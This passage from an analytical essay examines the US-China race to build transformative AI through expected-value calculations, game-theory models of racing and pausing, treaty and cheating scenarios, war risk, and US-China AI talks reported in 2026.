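The reply about families is weaker than it looks, because human extinction, unlike an old person's death, also removes the descendants whom both grandparents and grandchildren may hope for. Bostrom claims only that the person-affecting view may be one part of a better and more complicated view, not that it is correct. He answers the question of who should decide by saying that a patient can have the final say and still want someone to work out the odds.

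Another reader objects that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked extinction for slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The simple model does have this consequence, since it implies that any generation should accept a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years.

Even a modest concern for future generations would justify a considerably later launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then with Bostrom's own death rates, people alive today would live longest in expectation if AI were launched after 9.4 years, at a risk of about 19%. If they gave up a tenth of that expected lifespan, they could wait almost 20 years, which would cut the risk by two-thirds, to about 6% (own calculation).

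In a footnote, Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk stand for the expected share of people who die. For existing people, a 50% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of half of them. But on the impersonal view, the certain death of half would be far less bad, because the survivors could rebuild.

### Who would be in charge by then

The date also affects which state is likely to lead. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a scenario in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2045, and gives the United States and China about equal odds of leading by then. In the version of the 2024 calculation with linked dates, even odds would lower the value of the race from 0.82 to 0.75. On the impersonal view, a twenty-year delay that eliminated the American lead would break even if both countries cut their catastrophe risk by about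 57%, or about 4% a year (own calculation). Forethought adds that AI safety workers would have had twenty more years to prepare, although they might lack good ways to spend their money.

Each state's leaders will also change. niplav's value for a Chinese success depends partly on a judgement of Xi Jinping, who was born in 1953. In the calculation's early cluster of dates, China, building alone, succeeds around 2040, when Xi would be 87. The early cluster for the United States is centred on 2035, by which time Americans will have held two more presidential elections. A value based on the present leaders therefore suits an arrival in 2027 or 2028, but not most of the dates the calculation uses.

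Someone who thinks a country's present government is worse than usual should expect a later one to be better and so has a reason to wait, while someone who thinks it is better than usual has a reason to hurry. Suppose an American success would be worth 0.85 under the present government and 0.95 under a typical one, and the next election has a 50% chance of bringing in a typical one. Waiting four years raises the expected value of success to 0.90, an increase of about 6%. At today's death rate, about 3% of living people would die in those years, so the wait is worthwhile even on the person-affecting view. If the death rate were 2.5% a year, about 9.5% would die, and the wait would not be worthwhile on that view.

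A change of leadership can also make matters worse. If there is a 50% chance that new leaders take over in China before the technology arrives, and success under them is equally likely to be worth 0.95 or 0.4, the average value of a Chinese success falls from 0.80 to about 0.74. People who can't predict whether new leaders would be better or worse should leave the average unchanged and widen the range around it.

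### The 2024 calculation with the delay included

The table adds the delay to the 2024 calculation on the person-affecting view by multiplying each value by the share of today's people who are still alive when the technology arrives. It assumes a delay of four years if China builds alone and twenty for the consortium. One column uses Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, and the other uses today's rate of 62 million deaths a year out of roughly eight billion people (own calculation).

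| Option | Delay | Impersonal view | Existing people, 1 in 40 die each year | Existing people, today's number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| China alone | 4 years | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Consortium | 20 years | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

If 1 person in 40 dies each year, about 90% of people are alive after four years and 61% after twenty, so the consortium drops from first place to last. A successful negotiation would then be worse for existing people than a failed one, and even certain success could not justify standing aside to negotiate. To stay ahead in the ranking, a consortium would have to take less than about ten and a half years longer than the race.

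With today's number of deaths, the consortium still ranks first. That number will rise as the present population ages, so 0.83 is a little too high. But deaths among people now alive would have to average about 92 million a year, about 50% more than today, before the race ranked above the consortium. Even so, standing aside is harder to justify than on the impersonal view, because an American government would need about a 42% chance of forming the consortium, compared with about 12% if the delay does no harm.

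The multiplication assumes that success ends nearly all ordinary deaths, that everyone alive at the time benefits, and that people born during the wait don't count. It also ignores the value of the years spent waiting, which is reasonable if later lives last 1,400 years but not if they are no longer than ours. If they are no longer than ours, then even with 1 death in 40, the consortium beats the race unless life after success is more than about two and a half times as good as life now. The calculation also uses niplav's values for each state's success, although some of the reasons for them concern distant galaxies and would matter little to someone who cares only about the living.

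Counting the delay strengthens the case for racing over letting China build alone, whichever death rate is used, as long as the published catastrophe risks are right. With niplav's later risk estimates, standing aside was worth more than racing before counting the delay (0.47 against 0.35), and a four-year delay at an annual death rate of 1 in 40 lowers the 0.47 only to 0.42. If racing adds 15 percentage points of risk, existing people should also prefer to wait.

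## When the other state responds

In the 2024 calculation, China speeds up if the United States races. If the United States does not race, China takes four years longer to build transformative AI but is certain to build it first. Real governments would watch each other and adjust, which changes what a state loses by slowing down as well as what it loses by racing.

### A slower United States might still be first

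One of niplav's readers suggested replacing the certainty of a Chinese win with a probability. Let *r* be the chance that the United States is still first if it slows down instead of hurrying. Suppose that a slower American project has a catastrophe risk of 5%, half the racing figure, and that its success is still worth 0.95. An American win then contributes 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and slowing down is worth:

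**r × 0.9025 + (1 − r) × 0.7225**

This exceeds the race's 0.754 when *r* is above about 18%. The United States wins 53% of the simulated races, so it could lose two-thirds of its chance of winning and still do better by slowing down.

That result depends on drawing the two states' dates separately. It also assumes that China relaxes as much as it would with no rival, even though the United States is still building. The table shows the break-even value of *r* with each assumption changed (own calculation).

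| China's response | Dates drawn separately | Dates linked, US one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxes as if it were alone | 18% | 55% |
| Keeps hurrying | 43% | 69% |

With linked dates, a racing United States is first 84% of the time. It could therefore still break even after losing about ten months of its lead if China relaxed, or six months if China didn't. If China slowed by one month for every two months of American delay, the United States could wait twice as long. China might slow down without choosing to, because its laboratories learn a lot from American ones. The 5% is the weak point, since nobody knows whether a year of extra care would halve the risk.

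Racing can also provoke a response. A US congressional commission has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that such a programme could start the race it was meant to win. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one of several major priorities and seemed more interested in specific applications than in dominating the world with AGI. niplav accounts for some of this effect by assuming that American racing raises China's catastrophe risk from 15% to 20%.

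### How rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

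A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters. If μ is small, dropping precautions helps a team more than skill does.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε × *s* × *e*/μ. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and its AI is now a little more dangerous in those cases, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal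 when:

**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. More enmity or more teams make disaster more likely, and it becomes less likely when skill matters more. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams face a 60% risk of disaster (own calculation).

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it takes hardly any when a rival is close behind. The table gives results from the paper's formulas for two teams with μ = 1 (own calculation).

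| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0% | 42% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The 0.16 comes from niplav's values of 0.95 for an American success and 0.80 for a Chinese success in a race. Enmity is one minus the ratio of the value of the rival's success to the value of one's own, which here is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 0.16. Someone who thinks a Chinese success would be worth a tenth as much as an American one has an enmity of 0.9.

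niplav's values describe how good each future would be, but the governments' own values determine how recklessly they race. An observer could think the two successes nearly equal while both governments regard losing as a disaster. That observer should expect a dangerous race, and should also think that very little was at stake in who won it.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react later, and all teams have the same enmity. Nobody can measure μ for AI. The percentages in the table are therefore useful only for comparing one situation with another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. However, merging all of a country's laboratories would make it easier for a few insiders to seize power.

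### Why both states might hurry

Enmity as low as 0.16 can still be enough to start a race. Suppose that each state can take care or hurry, and that catastrophe risk is 5% if both take care, 10% if one hurries and 15% if both do. Each state is first half the time if they behave alike, but a state that hurries alone is first 90% of the time. Each values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.84. The risks and odds are invented, and the results are:

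| | China takes care | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **US takes care** | US 0.87, China 0.87 | US 0.77, China 0.89 |
| **US hurries** | US 0.89, China 0.77 | US 0.78, China 0.78 |

If China takes care, the United States gets 0.89 by hurrying and 0.87 by taking care. If China hurries, the United States gets 0.78 by hurrying and 0.77 by taking care. Hurrying is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both states hurry and get 0.78 each, although each would get 0.87 if both took care.

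In this example, the dilemma exists only if enmity is above about 0.13, and a slightly better opinion of the rival would be enough to end the race. When China isn't racing, niplav's figures give a ratio of 0.85/0.95. If each state valued the other's success at that fraction of its own, enmity would be about 0.11 and both states would take care whatever the other did (own calculation).

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

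*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race probably has a different structure. It responds partly to Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who says that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, but in Ash's view building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that didn't build one would have no way to retaliate, so he thinks a treaty could hold only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

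In the post's model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. A lone builder either wins or loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both sides. If both build, each has an even chance of being first and the same risk of losing control. Pausing is the best reply to a rival's pause when:

**risk of losing control > gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)**

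If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash says. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Above the threshold, the game is a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will help.

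Suppose a state values extinction at 0 and its own success at 1. It should be willing to join a mutual pause if the risk of extinction is above one minus the value it places on a world in which nobody builds transformative AI. If it values that world at 0.9, the threshold is 10%. For someone who counts only existing people, the threshold for a permanent pause is the 97% limit from Bostrom's simplest model. The threshold is lower for a pause that ends in a safer attempt.

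A commenter on the post gave two reasons to value winning more highly. Winning could mean controlling the resources of the reachable universe, a gain that might be larger than the loss from extinction. It could also save leaders from dying of old age. The post's author replied that most government officials aren't thinking about life extension, although some heads of AI companies might be. The commenter expects officials to start thinking about it around the time they take extinction seriously.

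How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, which depends only on what a state does when the other pauses, but it does affect how much the two sides have to trust each other. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 20%, a state should pause if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, the state needs to be 62% confident. If the risk is only just above 10%, it needs to be nearly certain (own calculation).

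If the race is a stag hunt, a treaty is possible in theory but not necessarily easy. The post concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who expects any agreement to be very unstable in a close race because a few months' lead could be permanent and breaking out of the agreement would be easy.

### Repetition, commitment and decision theory

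niplav's readers had a similar argument under the 2024 post. The one who objected that the calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed blamed *causal decision theory*, which tells people to judge an action only by what it causes. A causal decision theorist sees that hurrying is better whatever the other side does, and hurries. Under some rival theories, two exact copies of the same decision-maker should both hold back, because each can infer that the other will choose as it does.

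Another reader replied that the United States and China are nothing like copies of each other. They also make many decisions over time and can see each other's moves, so even a causal decision theorist may want to hold back to influence the rival's next move. In the table above, taking care is the better choice for the United States if China has at least a 56% chance of matching its choice (own calculation). If China would match that choice because it had observed it, this conclusion doesn't require an unusual decision theory.

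But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The readers disagreed about how seriously to take this argument. Real governments may not reason backwards this strictly, and a government that expects its rival to return favours may do well by cooperating at first.

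Cooperation can also survive if nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose each round had the payoffs in the table, and a state that was cheated hurried from then on. Both states would keep taking care as long as, after every round, there was at least an 11% chance of another (own calculation). That condition is demanding, and it becomes harder to meet as transformative AI approaches, because a state that expects the next system to give it permanent dominance has little reason to worry about its reputation.

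A threat to retaliate forever could commit a government to years of hostility over a misunderstanding. The two sides would also have to settle on the same pattern of cooperation among many possible ones. niplav thought that small changes in the payoffs could completely change such a model's predictions.

### Seeking a treaty while still racing

Several of niplav's readers pointed out that advocates of an international project can accept racing until the other powers sign. One argued that stopping first might make a treaty less likely, because China would have less reason to negotiate if it knew that the United States would never compete in response. Another proposed that the United States openly give up building AGI and threaten China with conventional force if China continued, but doubted that this was politically feasible.

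In reply, niplav sketched four possible results of negotiations. The United States and China might form a consortium and both comply, China might secretly cheat, the United States might secretly cheat, or they might fail to agree and both race. If failure only means going back to the race, the case for negotiating depends on how likely cheating is once a treaty exists.

Suppose that if the Chinese government cheats on the treaty, it is certain to build transformative AI first, with the risk and value that niplav gives it in a race. The treaty is then still better than racing if the chance of cheating is below about 66%, or 47% if the United States starts with a one-year lead and the simulation links the dates (own calculation). These thresholds are high because niplav expects a consortium to be much safer than either state.

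The readers also disagreed about whether anyone could detect cheating. One thought cheating would be unlikely if everyone could track the supply of AI chips and only the shared project could use large numbers of them. niplav was less confident, because a better algorithm might need fewer chips or different ones, and developers might learn to spread training across many sites.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a further obstacle in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Because civilian and military AI are often identical, inspectors would have to see so much of a country's military and economic secrets that governments would refuse them entry. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would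 make military AI recognisable, for example by using distinct hardware. This might prevent some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous civilian system.

### Racing when success isn't worth the risk

A developer may keep racing even if it would prefer that nobody built the technology. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

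Suppose, as an invented example, that two states each value a world without AGI at 0, winning at 10, losing at −5 and a catastrophe at −100, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds. Building alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so each state would prefer that nobody built. If its rival is going to build anyway, staying out is worth 0.8 × (−5) − 0.2 × 100 = −24. Joining the race with even odds of winning is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) − 0.2 × 100 = −18, so the state joins. This is another stag hunt, and both states would stay out if each could be sure that the other would.

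The model is also a reason to be careful about restricting computing power. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on precautions. In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. If states behaved the same way, an American slowdown that China could verify would be worth more than the table of break-even values suggests. But states, unlike firms, can regulate their own developers, and they may fear conquest more than a firm fears bankruptcy.

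Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a related puzzle. Standard investment theory predicts that people will delay a costly and very uncertain investment, yet the United States and China are both spending faster while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models the race as a game of pre-emption, in which each side moves early to prevent the other from moving first.

### War before anyone wins

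A state that expects to lose could attack before its rival finishes, perhaps by sabotaging data centres, killing researchers or bombing chip factories. Mateusz notes that even a state that expects to win has some incentive to strike, because it could still lose.

The 2024 calculation includes no war. If racing added a 4% chance of a war as bad as extinction, that would cancel its advantage over letting China build alone. With linked dates, it would take about 12%. These figures would double for a war that destroyed half the value of the future (own calculation). On the impersonal view, few wars would do that much damage, since survivors could rebuild, but a nuclear war could easily do so for someone who counts only people alive today. Standing aside also risks war, especially if the United States used force to keep China from building.

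Enmity also raises this danger. Suppose China is certain that the United States will win, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and could restore an even race by attacking. Under the payoffs in the earlier table, China would gain from attacking at an enmity of 0.16 only if the war destroyed less than about 3% of the future's value. At an enmity of 0.5, it could accept a loss of up to 29%. At an enmity of 1, almost any war would be better for China than letting the United States win (own calculation).

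In the collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, states have much less to fear from losing the race to build AGI. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still start a war.

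The contributors disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Miles Brundage thinks fast competition is dangerous because it makes companies and governments careless. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do is more dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her argument conflicts with the warning about information in *Racing to the Precipice*, but the two concern different dangers. Openness might make an attack by mistake less likely and still tempt two well-matched rivals to take fewer precautions.

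A race could also end without a winner. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. If AI makes both powers more dangerous but gives neither a decisive advantage, the result might resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars and a constant risk of escalation. Someone who expects lasting American dominance would then be overestimating the value of an American success.

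Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival that it has little to fear. Threats work badly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, offered some reassurance in December 2026 by saying that the United States was seeking neither the "strangulation of China" nor regime change (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). If Beijing believed him, it should become less hostile. But in the same talk he insisted on a balance of power that favours the United States.

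### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first session that month. They scheduled the next for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before leaving for China in November, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

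After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't slow the development of more powerful systems.

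Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent insists that American laboratories must keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said at the summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. None of this suggests that a consortium is close, although the two governments are closer to one than they would be if they had never discussed AI accidents.

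The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it isn't simple to run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country, which might mistake the accident for an attack if it had no warning.

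Such a report would also reveal something about what the other side's AI can do, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
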